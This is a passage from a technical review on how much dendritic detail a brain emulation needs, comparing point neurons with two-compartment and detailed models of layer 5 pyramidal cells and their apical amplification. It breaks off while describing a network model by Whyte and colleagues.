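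The limit also holds for the timing of individual spikes. If a modeller removes an apical current and adds b/a times as much current at the cell body, with the same time course, the neuron receives the same total input at every moment and fires the same spikes at the same times, whatever the reset rule.

In an amplifying cell, the ratio varies. For example, a hypothetical cell might fire only when Is is above 200 picoamperes, at a rate of 0.1 × (Is − 200) × (1 + Id/500) spikes per second. With 300 picoamperes at the cell body, an apical current of 500 raises the rate from 10 to 20, as would another 100 at the cell body. With 500 at the cell body, the same apical current raises the rate from 30 to 60, as would another 300 at the cell body. Below 200, the apical current has no effect. No choice of a, b and F gives all three results.

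Pastorelli and colleagues fitted the firing rate of their two-compartment model with two flat planes, one for low rates and one for the high rates that follow a calcium spike. Each plane has its own a and b, and a straight line separates the two regions. A point neuron could match this only if b/a were the same on both planes and the dividing line ran parallel to the lines of equal firing rate. Apical current alone moved the model into the high-rate region at 630 picoamperes, so a matching point neuron would make the same jump at a somatic current of 630 × b/a picoamperes. With somatic current alone, the two-compartment model never made the jump in the range they tested and behaved much like the point neuron they had used as a target.

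The ratio should also change with brain state. To imitate apical isolation, Pastorelli and colleagues lowered the resting voltages, made firing reduce the cell's excitability more, and in some versions weakened the coupling between compartments. The highest firing rate fell from about 80 spikes per second to about 12. Someone running a point-neuron emulation could change b in a similar way when the emulated brain falls asleep. But the ratio would still be fixed within each state, whereas amplification has to select some signals over others from moment to moment.

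### Too little weight or too much

The builders of an emulation have to give every synapse a weight. If they know where each synapse is but have not tuned the weights to reproduce apical effects, two simple ways of setting them go wrong in opposite directions.

An emulation's builders might weight each synapse by the effect it would have at the cell body if the dendrite were only a leaky cable. In Larkum's 1999 example, an apical pulse moved the voltage at the cell body by only 1.4 millivolts. If the cell body had to rise by 15 millivolts to fire, it would take eleven such pulses at once. With weights this small, tuft input would have almost no effect on output, yet in the slice, one pulse was enough to produce a burst when it followed a spike. The tuft's lack of influence would resemble apical isolation, but it would persist even when the emulated brain was awake.

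The builders might instead give tuft synapses the same weight as any others. Larkum and his colleagues' 2009 model of a layer 5 cell has about 4,000 synapses on the tuft, so feedback at full weight could easily make the cell fire, which is closer to apical drive than to amplification.

The builders could improve on these extremes by choosing an intermediate b, so that typical feedback stays below threshold by itself but adds spikes when the cell is already active. Some existing models of learning combine context with perception in single-compartment neurons, and Pastorelli and colleagues remark that these models need precise calibration of the contextual and perceptual currents. In a pyramidal neuron, the threshold for a calcium spike determines when tuft input affects firing, and the size of the spike determines how much. In a point neuron, b controls both, so lowering it to stop feedback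 from driving the cell also reduces what feedback can add to a response.

A network with badly weighted tufts might still look normal by the measures its builders use. *Data-driven reduction of dendritic morphologies with preserved dendro-somatic responses* warns that simplifying a neuron can lose the spatial arrangement of its inputs, and that modellers may then unknowingly ignore the role of that arrangement.

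### Does every input add at the cell body?

A point neuron adds each input at a fixed weight, regardless of activity at its other synapses. Cornejo, Bouazza-Arostegui and colleagues (2026), in *Highly attenuated dendritic propagation of isolated synaptic potentials in vivo*, tested something close to this assumption in living mice. They made pyramidal neurons in layers 2 and 3 of the touch cortex produce a protein whose fluorescence follows voltage, then imaged the basal dendrites 350 times per second while an electrode recorded the voltage at the cell body. They focused on spines, the tiny protrusions where most excitatory synapses sit.

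In one experiment, researchers used a laser to activate axons in a spot about 10 micrometres wide beside a dendrite. Where the response seemed to start in a spine, the voltage rose by an average of 10.8 millivolts in the spine and 7.4 in the neighbouring stretch of dendrite, but only 0.28 at the cell body. Treating the dendrite as a passive cable gave a predicted rise of 2.72 millivolts at the cell body, nearly ten times the measured value. Similarly, when the cell body was at rest, about 80% of the spontaneous events in spines had little or no detectable effect on it.

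The result was very different when an electrode about a millimetre away activated many axons at once. The voltage in the cell body rose by 13.3 millivolts on average, although the voltage in the spines rose by only 5.0.

The researchers acknowledge that simple addition could explain the larger response, so the response does not show that an input counts only when others arrive with it. Adding 47 inputs of 0.28 millivolts would give about 13.3 millivolts, and these cells typically have some 8,000 excitatory synapses. The researchers do not know how many of them the electrode activated. If the inputs simply add, a point neuron with very small weights could produce the same response.

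Isolated events were defined partly by the absence of a detectable voltage change at the cell body, so a small average change there is less surprising. But this selection can't fully explain the result, because the average at the cell body was still only 0.37 millivolts among all 172 spines with a clear response to the laser.

The experiment does count against calculating the weights from a passive cable model, which would make isolated inputs far too strong. Correcting for distance would not help much, because the loss was almost unrelated to how far the spine was from the cell body. Cornejo and colleagues suspect that background activity and inhibition along the dendrite absorb much of the current. Both vary with brain state, so the correct weights may too.

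The study provides less evidence about the apical tuft, because the spines were on basal dendrites, roughly 100 micrometres from the cell body. Almost all the mice were anaesthetised, but signals also weakened strongly in awake animals in a smaller control experiment.

Work on a similar cell gives the point neuron more support. Ujfalussy, Makara and colleagues (2018), in *Global and Multiplexed Dendritic Computations under In Vivo-like Conditions*, used a detailed model of a layer 2/3 pyramidal neuron and adjusted its input until its dendrites behaved like those recorded in the visual cortex of living mice. More than 600 excitatory and 200 inhibitory synapses delivered constantly changing input. The researchers then tried to predict the voltage at the cell body with simpler formulas. A single weighted sum followed by a single curve, which they call a "point neuron" model, predicted it with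 over 90% accuracy. Results were similar for two other types of cell.

They also showed that simple laboratory stimuli can exaggerate the differences between models. Versions of their model with different amounts of NMDA receptor current responded very differently when up to 40 neighbouring synapses were stimulated in quick succession. With lifelike input, they responded almost identically, apart from a small constant difference in voltage. The four-pulse example may exaggerate differences in the same way.

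That result challenges the view that point neurons are obviously inadequate, but it doesn't settle the matter for layer 5. Ujfalussy and colleagues predicted voltage below the threshold for a spike, so we can't tell from their score whether the formula would produce the right bursts. Cells in the upper layers are also closer to the surface than layer 5 cells and have shorter trunks. The model's excitatory inputs were grouped into clusters with different visual preferences, rather than split between feedforward input at one end and feedback at the other. And because accuracy was averaged over time, a formula could miss every calcium spike and still score well if the spikes occupied 5% of the time.

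### Repairs that keep the point neuron

If feedback needs to have a variable effect, the most obvious repair is a gate on the apical weights:

rate = F(a·Is + G·b·Id)

When G is zero, the cell is in apical isolation. A program could model changes in state by closing the gate during sleep and opening it during waking. To model amplification, it would also have to make the gate depend on whether the cell has just fired. If the gate opens for 10 milliseconds after each spike, feedback that arrives in that window has an effect, but feedback that arrived just before the spike is lost unless the program has stored it.

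Storing it requires a running total, A, that grows with apical input and fades with time:

dA/dt = −A/τ + Id

This has the same form as the equation for a leaky voltage. The repaired neuron now has a passive dendrite in all but name.

A burst rule also needs a second total. The rule might add two spikes whenever the cell fires while A is above some level, and have a separate clause that produces a burst when A is very high. This reproduces all four cases in the table. Pastorelli and colleagues report that some learning models assume a rule of this sort, and object that it has no biological grounding. A bigger problem for an emulation is that the rule covers only the cases its author thought of. The lasting effect of inhibition on calcium spikes, for example, would need another clause.

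Li, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Dendritic computations captured by an effective point neuron model*, kept a single voltage and changed how inputs combine. They placed two pipettes beside the apical trunk of pyramidal cells from the rat hippocampus, a brain area important for memory. One delivered an excitatory transmitter about 100 micrometres from the cell body and the other an inhibitory transmitter about 50 micrometres away. The response to both together did not match the sum of the two currents measured separately. The missing part was proportional to their product:

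I = gE(εE − V) + gI(εI − V) + α·gE·gI·(εE − V)

Here gE and gI are the strengths of the excitatory and inhibitory inputs, measured as conductances at the cell body, and εE and εI are the voltages towards which they push the cell. The coefficient α depends on where the synapses are and how far apart in time the inputs arrive, but not on the inputs' strength. α was negative in the experiment, so ordinary point neurons underestimate inhibition. If both inputs are at the cell body, α is zero and the usual sum is correct.

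Li and colleagues report that a point neuron with such terms can detect coincidences, perform logical operations and distinguish the direction in which a sequence of inputs moves along the dendrite. It still has only one voltage, but its response depends on the positions of its synapses. However, each pair of synapses can have its own coefficient, and a cell with 10,000 synapses has about 50 million pairs. The measurements also came from small responses below threshold. In their simulations, two excitatory inputs on the trunk together produced less current than the sum of their separate currents. A calcium spike has the opposite effect, amplifying the response, and modeling it would require more than these terms.

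### A second unit for the dendrite

Instead of complicating one point neuron, a modeller could use several for each cell. Poirazi, Brannon and Mel (2003), in *Pyramidal neuron as two-layer neural network*, simulated a hippocampal pyramidal cell in detail and activated dozens of synapses spread over its apical dendrites. They could predict its firing rate with the formula

rate = g(Σ wⱼ s(xⱼ))

Each xⱼ is the total input to one thin branch, and the several dozen branches act as separate units. Each branch's output follows an S-shaped curve s, which stays low for weak input, rises steeply and then levels off. The cell body adds these outputs, weighted by wⱼ, and applies its own threshold curve g.

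Experiments on real cells support the idea that branches act as separate units. *Computational subunits in thin dendrites of pyramidal cells* reports that in rat cortex, two nearby inputs on the same branch combined along an S-shaped curve, while inputs on different branches added linearly. A point neuron cannot produce both results because it combines all its inputs in a single sum.

Two layers also allow operations that one ordinary unit cannot perform. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* describes a model of a human layer 2/3 cell whose apical dendrite produces a calcium spike when either of two pathways is active but not when both are. A point neuron whose firing rate only rises with its total input cannot do this, because if each pathway alone makes it fire, both together must too.

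But the two-layer formula only partly solves the fixed-ratio problem. With one apical unit, the rate is g(a·Is + w·s(Id)), and the effect of apical input relative to somatic input is w·s′(Id)/a, where s′ is the slope of the S-shaped curve. This ratio changes with apical input but not with somatic input. In BAC firing it must depend on both, because a spike at the cell body makes the dendrite more responsive. The apical unit must therefore also receive a signal from the somatic unit. Poirazi and colleagues were predicting average firing rates, for which the order of events within a few milliseconds may matter less.

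The number of extra units is also uncertain. Wybo, Torben-Nielsen and colleagues (2019) found that a dendritic tree has substantially fewer independent units than branches, and that synaptic input could change the number and size of the units, so a fixed set of units is an approximation. One unit may also be too few for cells other than pyramidal neurons. *Challenging the point neuron dogma* argues that fast-spiking basket cells, which are inhibitory, integrate their inputs in two stages.

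### When two point neurons are one neuron

A programmer can build a two-compartment neuron from two leaky point neurons. The first step is to let current flow between them in proportion to the difference in their voltages, as it does through the direct electrical contacts between many real neurons. This gives exactly the pair of equations given earlier for a two-compartment neuron, with J, the term for the dendrite's active currents, set to zero. To get calcium spikes, the programmer adds the calcium and potassium currents to the second unit and removes its ordinary spike and reset. The backward spike can be modeled as a synapse, because simple synapse models already change the second neuron's voltage briefly after each spike in the first. The program then computes the same numbers at every step as the two-compartment model, and differs from it only in whether the units are labeled as one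 cell or two.

Simulation software already works this way. In a basic example in *Introducing the Dendrify framework for incorporating dendrites to spiking neural networks*, the cell body is an integrate-and-fire unit electrically connected to two dendrites. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs*, which concerns artificial networks, counts a point neuron and an active dendrite each as one nonlinear summing unit. By that count, a layer of eight point neurons with eight inputs each has 64 connections, the same number as a layer of four neurons with four dendrites each and four inputs per dendrite.

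The match is exact only if current can flow continuously between the units. In a network where units communicate by spikes alone, a dendritic unit could still send the cell body a long excitatory current whenever it fired. This would imitate a calcium spike but leave out the smaller voltage changes that also pass along a real dendrite.

Phillips and colleagues define point neurons as cells that integrate all their synaptic inputs, "either linearly or non-linearly", and signal how far the net sum exceeds a threshold. They contrast these with two-point neurons, which have two functionally distinct sets of input. Their definition depends on how the inputs combine rather than how many voltages the program stores. A neuron with a gate and a separate total for apical input would count as two-point even if its programmer called it a point neuron with an extra variable. Li and colleagues' neuron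 is harder to classify because it has a single voltage but no single set of fixed weights.

An emulation built entirely from point units could therefore reproduce apical amplification if it used at least two units, connected in both directions, for each pyramidal neuron. An emulation cannot do this if it gives each biological cell only one voltage and one sum with fixed weights, however accurately its builders measure the wiring.

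## How little dendrite would be enough?

Two units are very few for a cell with dozens of branches and many kinds of ion channel. But the apical dendrite theories are about what the cell does with its inputs, and they leave out most of that detail.

### What a model neuron has to do

The theories place three requirements on a model of a layer 5 pyramidal neuron.

1. It must keep two sites of input apart, so that feedback to the tuft can have a different effect from feedforward input near the cell body.
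2. It must respond to coincidence with a burst. Tuft input that is too weak to make the cell fire must turn a single spike into several when input near the cell body arrives at about the same time.
3. Its coupling must be adjustable. Neuromodulators and the higher-order thalamus must be able to change how much the tuft affects the cell's output, down to no effect at all.

Apical amplification also needs inhibition that can silence the tuft without stopping the cell body from firing, because inhibitory cells determine which signals the cortex amplifies. A model can include this by giving each compartment its own inhibitory input. A network of such cells would also need a thalamus that receives their bursts and sends input back to the tufts.

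Neither theory depends on the number of branches, the exact voltage during a spike or which potassium channel ends it. If two models burst on the same occasions and lose their coupling under the same conditions, neither theory gives a reason to prefer the one with more channels.

Metabotropic receptors are harder to classify. They matter to Suzuki and Aru's argument because they control coupling, but a model could represent that control with a single number.

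The other detail is the NMDA spike. One NMDA spike is not enough to trigger a calcium spike, so the response depends on which tuft synapses are active together as well as on how many. A single apical compartment responds only to the total. Marvan and colleagues hold that the tuft reduces its inputs to one value anyway, so a single compartment may be enough for their theory. But an emulation that used one could still amplify different signals than the original brain would.

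### A neuron with two voltages

In the two-compartment model of Pastorelli and colleagues, the active current J in the dendrite is the sum of a calcium current and a potassium current:

J = gCa·m·h·(ECa − V₂) + gK·n·(EK − V₂)

The variable m grows as the dendrite's voltage V₂ rises and opens the calcium channels, while h shrinks at high voltage and closes them again. The variable n, which measures how far the potassium channels are open, moves towards

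1 / (1 + (K/[Ca])ᵖ)

where [Ca] is the calcium concentration, K is the concentration at which the channels are half open, and p sets how sharply they respond.

In their preprint, Pastorelli and colleagues list 31 parameters for this neuron, 15 of which describe the two currents and the calcium. Their evolutionary search began with 100 candidates with random values within biologically plausible limits. The team ran it for 100 generations and repeated the search 30 times.

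Some of the scores that guided the search came from brief pulses like those in Larkum's slices. For others, the program held constant currents at both sites for two seconds and checked that the calcium channels opened and closed afterwards, and that the firing rate rose smoothly with either current. A third set compared the neuron without apical input to a standard point neuron. A modeller can therefore put the new neuron into an existing network and expect familiar behaviour as long as the tufts receive no input.

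Most of the searches found a usable neuron. Pastorelli and colleagues suggest that natural evolution could therefore have found apical mechanisms easily. That inference seems weak, because their search rewarded the desired behaviour directly. The result shows that a two-compartment model can behave as the theories describe, but it is not evidence that real neurons do.

The search produced only the amplifying neuron. To get the other two modes, the team changed a few values by hand to represent the effects of acetylcholine and noradrenaline. One of these values, b, sets how much each spike reduces the cell's excitability.

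| Mode | Coupling conductance | Resting voltages | b | Highest firing rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amplification | As fitted | As fitted | 40–60 | Up to 80 per second |
| Isolation | Zero | 5 millivolts lower | 200 | About 10 per second |
| Drive | As fitted | 2 millivolts lower | 10–20 | Well over 100 per second |

Isolation follows trivially from these settings, since a dendrite with no connection to the cell body can't affect it. So the model meets the third requirement only in part, because its coupling can change but nothing in the model changes it. An emulation would need a rule that ties the coupling to the activity of its simulated thalamus and neuromodulators. The mouse experiments give only the direction of the effect, and the rule would also need intermediate coupling values.

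Amplification and drive are also less distinct in the model than in theory. Even with the amplification settings, a strong enough apical current alone makes the neuron fire rapidly. Whether apical input amplifies the neuron's firing or drives it therefore depends partly on how much feedback the rest of the network sends.

For large networks, Pastorelli and colleagues propose replacing the neuron with the two planes they fitted to its firing rate, plus a region where the rate is zero. This function, called ThetaPlanes, has no voltages and needs only the somatic current Is and the apical current Id:

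- rate = 0 if the currents are too weak to make the neuron fire;
- rate = a₁·Is + b₁·Id + d₁ if it fires without calcium spikes;
- rate = a₂·Is + b₂·Id + d₂ if it fires with them.

In fitting the low-rate plane, the team left out firing below 10 spikes per second, which they expected to matter little for learning.

ThetaPlanes keeps the two inputs separate and makes the neuron fire much faster when both are strong. But it has no memory, so it can't register that tuft input arrived 5 milliseconds after a spike, and it produces a firing rate where the real cell produces a burst. That may be enough if coupling matters because it strengthens the cell's output, but it isn't enough if the timing of individual spikes matters. Pastorelli and colleagues intend ThetaPlanes mainly for artificial networks and have yet to test what it adds to them.

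### How closely does it match a real cell?

The scores for brief pulses were based on the number of spikes, which a model neuron can get right while differing from a real cell in other ways. In the 2025 version of the model, an apical pulse that causes no spike still raises the voltage at the cell body by 15 millivolts, compared with 1.4 millivolts in Larkum's 1999 example. The model's dendrite needs about 1.4 times as much current to set off a burst alone as it does when paired with a spike, whereas the rat's needed four times as much.

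The model's two sites are thus less separate than the rat's. A tuft pulse that nearly makes the cell fire by itself will make it fire whenever the cell body is already slightly excited. This is closer to ordinary addition than to amplification. Another search that also scored the voltage at the cell body might correct this. The mismatch may equally result from using only two compartments, because in a real cell the long trunk weakens the tuft's signal before it reaches the cell body.

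Pastorelli and colleagues leave the effect of different delays between the two pulses for later work. They tested the apical mechanisms in single neurons and used a network only to measure the computing resources it needed. They also tried a larger version of the neuron model, with six tuft compartments and eight basal ones, each able to produce NMDA spikes. It still produced a burst when the two pulses arrived together, without refitting.

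### Detail without a calcium spike

A detailed multicompartment model can match the rat neuron more closely. In *Models of Neocortical Layer 5b Pyramidal Cells*, Hay, Hill and colleagues (2011) started from the reconstructed branches of one rat neuron and searched for values of 22 parameters, most of them channel densities, that would reproduce its behaviour. They defined that behaviour by 20 features measured in real cells. Ten described BAC firing, such as the width of the calcium spike, and ten described how the cell fires when a steady current enters at the cell body. A model passed if every feature lay within two or three standard deviations of the experimental average.

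In one of the resulting models, a pulse to the tuft moved the voltage at the cell body by only 2.5 millivolts, and triggering a calcium spike from the dendrite alone took five times the current. Both figures are close to Larkum's.

Hay and colleagues found 899 models that passed the test for BAC firing and 52 that passed the test for steady current. A model that passed one test often failed the other. In their example from the group of 52, the cell body fired correctly, but the dendrite could not produce a calcium spike even under strong stimulation.

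That failure matters for emulation because recordings from the cell body are much easier to get than recordings from dendrites. Builders who tuned a neuron to cell-body recordings could end up with one that has elaborate dendrites and fires accurately but has no coupling. By the theories' standards, such a neuron would be worse than the two-compartment model.

A search for all 20 features together failed to produce both behaviours, although it used 5,000 candidates over 2,000 generations. The team then took the BAC-firing model that responded best to steady current, kept its dendrite unchanged, and searched again for the values at the cell body. This gave four models that passed the tests for both behaviours. In real cells, a train of spikes at the cell body sets off a calcium spike once it is fast enough, on average at about 100 spikes per second. One of the four models did the same, although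 the team had not fitted it to this behaviour.

The model cell's response also depends on its background input. At rest, the two pulses could be up to 10 or 15 milliseconds apart, depending on their order, and still set off a calcium spike. When Hay and colleagues added a steady current to imitate the more active cortex of a living animal, the window narrowed to 5 milliseconds, and the tuft pulse alone made the cell fire once. If this holds in real brains, the rule that tuft input causes no spikes by itself is at best approximate, and a two-compartment model that breaks it slightly is not obviously wrong.

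### Removing compartments

Another approach starts from a detailed model and removes compartments until something breaks. Willem Wybo, who also worked on the Pastorelli model, developed a method for this with colleagues at the University of Bern, described in *Data-driven reduction of dendritic morphologies with preserved dendro-somatic responses*. The user picks the places on the neuron that should keep their own voltage. The program then works out how much a small steady current at each place changes the voltage at every other place, and puts the results in a table of numbers, the matrix Z. The leak and coupling conductances of the simpler model form another matrix, G. The two models respond alike if

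Z·G = I

where I is the identity matrix, with ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The unknown conductances enter this equation linearly, so the program can compute the best fit directly and needs no evolutionary search. It repeats the step for each type of ion channel, and then sets the capacitances so that voltages fade at the right speed.

Wybo's team applied the method to Hay's neuron. With 11 compartments, including one every 100 micrometres along the apical trunk, the simplified neuron still produced a calcium spike when the two pulses coincided. They then removed the trunk compartments, leaving five. Strong input could still produce a calcium spike, but pairing the two pulses no longer produced a burst.

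Wybo's team thinks the five-compartment model probably fails because it has too little of the signaling that sodium channels in the trunk carry between the cell body and the tuft. The two-compartment model succeeds because its programmers wrote the backward spike in by hand. The number of compartments is therefore a poor guide to whether a neuron meets the theories' requirements. A better guide is whether the model includes, in some form, each step by which the two ends of the cell affect one another.

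*Transient boosting of action potential backpropagation for few-shot temporal pattern learning* illustrates that a second compartment does not guarantee apical amplification. Sivori and Fukai (2025) gave a neuron two compartments and let each spike briefly strengthen the coupling between them, which helped it learn repeated patterns of input within a few presentations. This coupling is more flexible than the one Pastorelli and colleagues used. But the dendrite cannot produce spikes of its own, and it receives all the input, so the neuron does not separate feedback from feedforward input. Sivori and Fukai were studying learning and had no reason to separate them. An emulation that used their neuron unchanged would therefore lack apical amplification.

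Some simplification methods preserve the wrong thing for this purpose. *Neuron_Reduce*, the program described in *An efficient analytical reduction of detailed nonlinear neuron models*, replaces each large dendrite with a single cylinder. It preserves the effect of a small current in the dendrite on the cell body, but not how strongly the dendrite responds where the current enters. Events such as local dendritic spikes therefore start under different conditions, and very local ones disappear. *DendroTweaks, an interactive approach for unraveling dendritic dynamics* describes a newer tool that extends the method so that a modeller can choose how much of the branching to keep.

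### Copying every response

Attempts to copy everything a neuron does give much higher estimates of its complexity. Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020), in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, trained artificial networks to predict the output of a detailed model of a layer 5 neuron from the spikes arriving at its synapses, and needed a network with seven layers. The published version (2021) gives a range of five to eight layers. ELSC's *In the Spotlight*, from the researchers' own institute, equates one cortical neuron to 600–900 artificial point neurons.

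Even if a pyramidal neuron is equivalent to hundreds of point neurons, two compartments may be less inadequate than they look, because most of the depth of the network needed to copy it seems to come from the NMDA receptors in its thin branches. In an early draft, Beniaguev and colleagues reported that a network with one hidden layer could copy the pyramidal neuron if its synapses had no NMDA receptors, and that one hidden unit was enough to copy an integrate-and-fire point neuron.

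The number of artificial units needed also depends heavily on their type. Beniaguev's network carried no internal state from one moment to the next, so it had to compute the cell's condition afresh from a long stretch of past input. The model in *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues, 2023) has such a state, made up of memory units that each fade at their own rate. At every time step, a small network with one hidden layer uses the recent input and the current memory to compute how the memory should change. A weighted sum of the memory units then gives the probability of a spike.

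Spieler and colleagues trained the leaky memory neuron on the same data, in which 1,278 input channels feed the model of Hay and colleagues. They measured success by the chance that the copy gives a higher spike probability to a random moment with a spike than to a random moment without one. Beniaguev's group had proposed 0.991 as good enough, and their network needed about 10 million adjustable parameters to reach it. The leaky memory neuron needed 53,000, and a version that first adds up neighbouring synapses, as a branch might, needed 8,000.

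So "hundreds of point neurons" describes one way of copying the cell, not a property of the cell. The number of memory units is probably more informative. Spieler and colleagues needed about 20 for an accurate copy, and only a few when they copied a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. The two-compartment neuron has seven internal variables: two voltages, the calcium concentration, the three channel variables m, h and n, and one for the loss of excitability after spikes. The gap between seven and 20 is much smaller than the gap between two and 900.

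Even 20 may be more than the theories require, because they don't require the copy to reproduce every response. Reproducing every response means predicting individual spikes to the millisecond for any pattern of activity across more than a thousand inputs, including the effect of activating three particular synapses on a thin basal branch in a certain order. The theories distinguish only two groups of inputs, and the relevant response is whether the cell bursts when both are active. A copy could mistime many spikes and still meet all three requirements, just as a model can predict a cell's average firing rate without predicting its individual spikes. *Dendrites and Efficiency*, a review, draws the same contrast between Beniaguev's study and earlier ones, which aimed to match only the average rate.

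A perfect copy could still fall short of what the theories require, because Spieler's neuron learned from a cell with fixed channel properties and so reproduces only one state of the brain. Its memory units do not correspond to the tuft or the cell body, and it has no coupling conductance that a simulated anaesthetic could lower. To cover other states, it would need training on the cell in several states, with the neuromodulators added as inputs. The model could also score highly while failing to reproduce calcium spikes, if they are rare in the training data.

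Emulating a particular person may require the stricter standard anyway, because details that don't affect whether the emulation has experiences could still affect what it remembers or decides. ELSC notes that it is not yet known which of a neuron's capabilities the brain uses.

### What a brain scan would have to supply

The builders of an emulation choose its "level of biophysical detail" (*The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 launched*), and that choice determines what they have to measure. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) identifies data, rather than hardware or algorithms, as the main obstacle to better emulations. According to the report, nobody has yet recorded the activity of any animal's whole brain at the level of single neurons.

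**Synapse location** is the easiest to get. Electron microscopy of preserved tissue shows synapses and the branches they sit on, although researchers have so far mapped only small brains and small pieces of large ones with it. A two-compartment model requires only that each synapse be assigned to one end of the cell. Some cases will be unclear, such as the thalamic synapses that Bast and colleagues found high on the trunk.

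Models with more compartments need more precise synapse positions, but not always exact ones. Wybo's team worked out when a modeller can move a synapse to the nearest compartment and adjust its strength to compensate. This works if the synapse is electrically close to the compartment or its input is fairly steady, but it fails for distant synapses with strong, sudden input, the kind that produces NMDA spikes.

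The scan also has to cover the areas that send feedback. *Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry* describes a large model of the rat's touch cortex in which every neuron has detailed dendrites. Its builders added noisy input at the cell body to make up for missing synapses from outside the modelled region. The neurons have tufts, but the tufts lack much of the long-range feedback that the theories are about.

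**Channel densities** are much harder to determine, because ordinary electron microscopy does not show ion channels. Modellers infer them by fitting a model to electrical recordings from living cells, but they can record from only a few places on each dendrite. Wybo's team warn that detailed models can have tens of thousands of parameters, far more than such recordings can determine. Even the list of channels is uncertain. Mandge, Ranjan and colleagues (2025) point out that modellers commonly use generic currents. In *Biophysically detailed neuron models with genetically defined ion channels*, they try to replace these with currents from channels that particular genes encode.

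The work of Hay and colleagues suggests that an emulation would not need to find one exact set of densities, since 899 different sets of values gave acceptable BAC firing. But some values had little room to vary. The search allowed any density of dendritic sodium channels between 0 and 200 picosiemens per square micrometre, and every acceptable model of the first neuron fell between 101 and 133.5.

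The right density also depends on the shape of the cell. When Hay and colleagues put the fitted values into a second, similar neuron, its dendrite was too excitable, and a single pulse at the cell body set off a burst without any tuft input. That neuron needed a sodium density between 84 and 95.5, which doesn't overlap with the first range. In a third neuron, whose trunk divided only 200 micrometres from the cell body, they found no acceptable values for BAC firing.

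A builder who combined accurate shapes with average channel densities could therefore give many cells too much or too little coupling. The builder could instead search, for each scanned shape, for densities that make the cell burst when its inputs coincide. That would probably work for most thick-tufted cells, but it would assume coupling, and so add it to any cells that lacked it in the original brain.

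**Receptors and neuromodulators** are the least accessible. To reproduce changes in coupling, a detailed model needs the distribution of acetylcholine, noradrenaline and metabotropic glutamate receptors along the dendrite. Current whole-brain models use much coarser data. EBRAINS's *New brain model suggests how regional chemistry shapes large-scale neural activity* describes a model of the human cortex that includes differences in receptor density between regions, but not where the receptors are on each cell. A two-compartment model could use less data, perhaps one curve for each cell type that relates coupling to the level of each neuromodulator. Researchers would have to measure that curve in living tissue, because a preserved brain no longer responds to neuromodulators.

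For the two-compartment approach, measurements from living cells of each type might supply most of what a scan can't show. Wybo's team found that fitting a simple model directly to recordings was more accurate than building a detailed model of the cell and then reducing it, and direct fitting doesn't require reconstructing the branches. Such measurements exist mainly for rodents. Wybo, Beniaguev and Spieler also tested their simplifications against Hay's model of a rat neuron, so their results are evidence about how to simplify one model of one rat cell. Human cells may need more parts. According to *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons*, a model of a human layer 2/3 cell could produce about 25 independent NMDA spikes at once, compared with 14 in a rat cell.

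## Does a simulated cortex behave differently with point neurons?

A point neuron that responds wrongly to a pair of pulses might still be good enough in a network, where thousands of other inputs arrive at once and the builders can adjust the connections to compensate. Some modellers have varied the coupling in networks of two-compartment cells. Others have built the same circuit with and without dendrites and compared the activity.

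### Turning the coupling up and down

*A thalamocortical substrate for integrated information via critical synchronous bursting* (2023), by Brandon Munn and colleagues, describes a simulated network of two-compartment layer 5 cells in which input from the higher-order thalamus controls the coupling between the compartments. The team measured integrated information, the quantity that integrated information theory ties to consciousness. Nobody can compute it exactly for a sizable network, and Whyte and colleagues, who include Munn, describe the team's measure as approximate.

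Integrated information was highest when thalamic input made the cells burst together in a pattern that kept changing. At that point, their firing was varied but broadly correlated across cells. The peak occurred at about the bursting rate recorded in real layer 5 cells.

Suzuki and Aru cite the same modelling study for their claim that hindering dendritic integration causes a "drastic breakdown in the cause–effect repertoire". In integrated information theory, a cause–effect repertoire describes which past and future states a system's present state makes likely. The abstract of the 2023 study mentions neither a repertoire nor a breakdown. It reports where integrated information is greatest, which implies that it is lower when coupling is weaker, but not that it collapses. Because the claim and the peak come from the same study, they are one piece of evidence, and describing the peak is the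 safer way to report it.

It is also unclear what the network would be worse at with less integrated information. *A model of thalamo-cortical interaction for incremental binding in mental contour-tracing* says that these simulations do not imply a specific algorithmic function and are better read as an argument about transmitting information efficiently.

In *Arousal tunes neuronal avalanches across a directed percolation critical point*, Munn, Whyte and colleagues (2026) simulated 4,900 cells on a grid, where each cell excited its near neighbours and inhibited those further away. They varied only the coupling, β, which sets how likely dendritic input is to make a cell burst. The inputs to the cell bodies and dendrites had the same statistics in every run.

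The dendrite in this model is only a gate. The cell body is an Izhikevich neuron, a kind of point neuron with a voltage v and a second variable u that makes it less excitable. After each spike, v resets to c and u increases by d. When the gate opens, c rises from −65 to −55 and d falls from 8 to 4. Each spike then leaves the cell closer to its threshold and reduces its excitability less, so the cell fires a burst.

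Munn and colleagues tracked ρ, the share of neurons bursting at a given moment, and calculated the network's susceptibility:

χ = N(⟨ρ²⟩ − ⟨ρ⟩²)

N is the number of neurons sampled, and the angle brackets mean an average over time. Susceptibility is high when the share of bursting neurons fluctuates widely, which suggests that a small disturbance can spread far. At low β, bursts were rare and soon died out. At intermediate β, they travelled across the grid in cascades, and susceptibility peaked. At high β, bursting became synchronous across the whole grid.

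If β were zero, the gate would never open and every cell would be an ordinary point neuron. The low end of the curve therefore shows roughly the effect of removing the dendrites and changing nothing else. The cells still fire, but the cascades of bursts disappear.

An emulation's builders would probably change something else, perhaps by strengthening the connections so that single spikes spread as far as bursts had. One of the results suggests this might work. At the peak, the sizes and durations of the cascades followed the laws of directed percolation, a mathematical model of how activity spreads through a system or dies out. Directed percolation is a universality class, meaning that systems made of very different parts follow the same laws near the transition. This is a reason to think that the details of single cells matter little to these large-scale statistics.

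The team also reanalysed recordings of 289 bursting neurons in an awake mouse, using pupil size as a measure of arousal. Bursting increased steadily with arousal, while susceptibility peaked at intermediate to high levels, much as in the model. This supports a link between arousal and the spread of bursts, but it does not show that dendrites caused the bursts, because the electrodes recorded only spikes.

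### Two images competing in one network

The model of Whyte and colleagues comes closer to simulating perception. It has 90 layer 5 cells and 90 inhibitory cells arranged in a ring, where each position corresponds to the orientation of a line. Each of ten thalamic cells receives input from nine neighbouring layer 5 cells and excites their apical dendrites.

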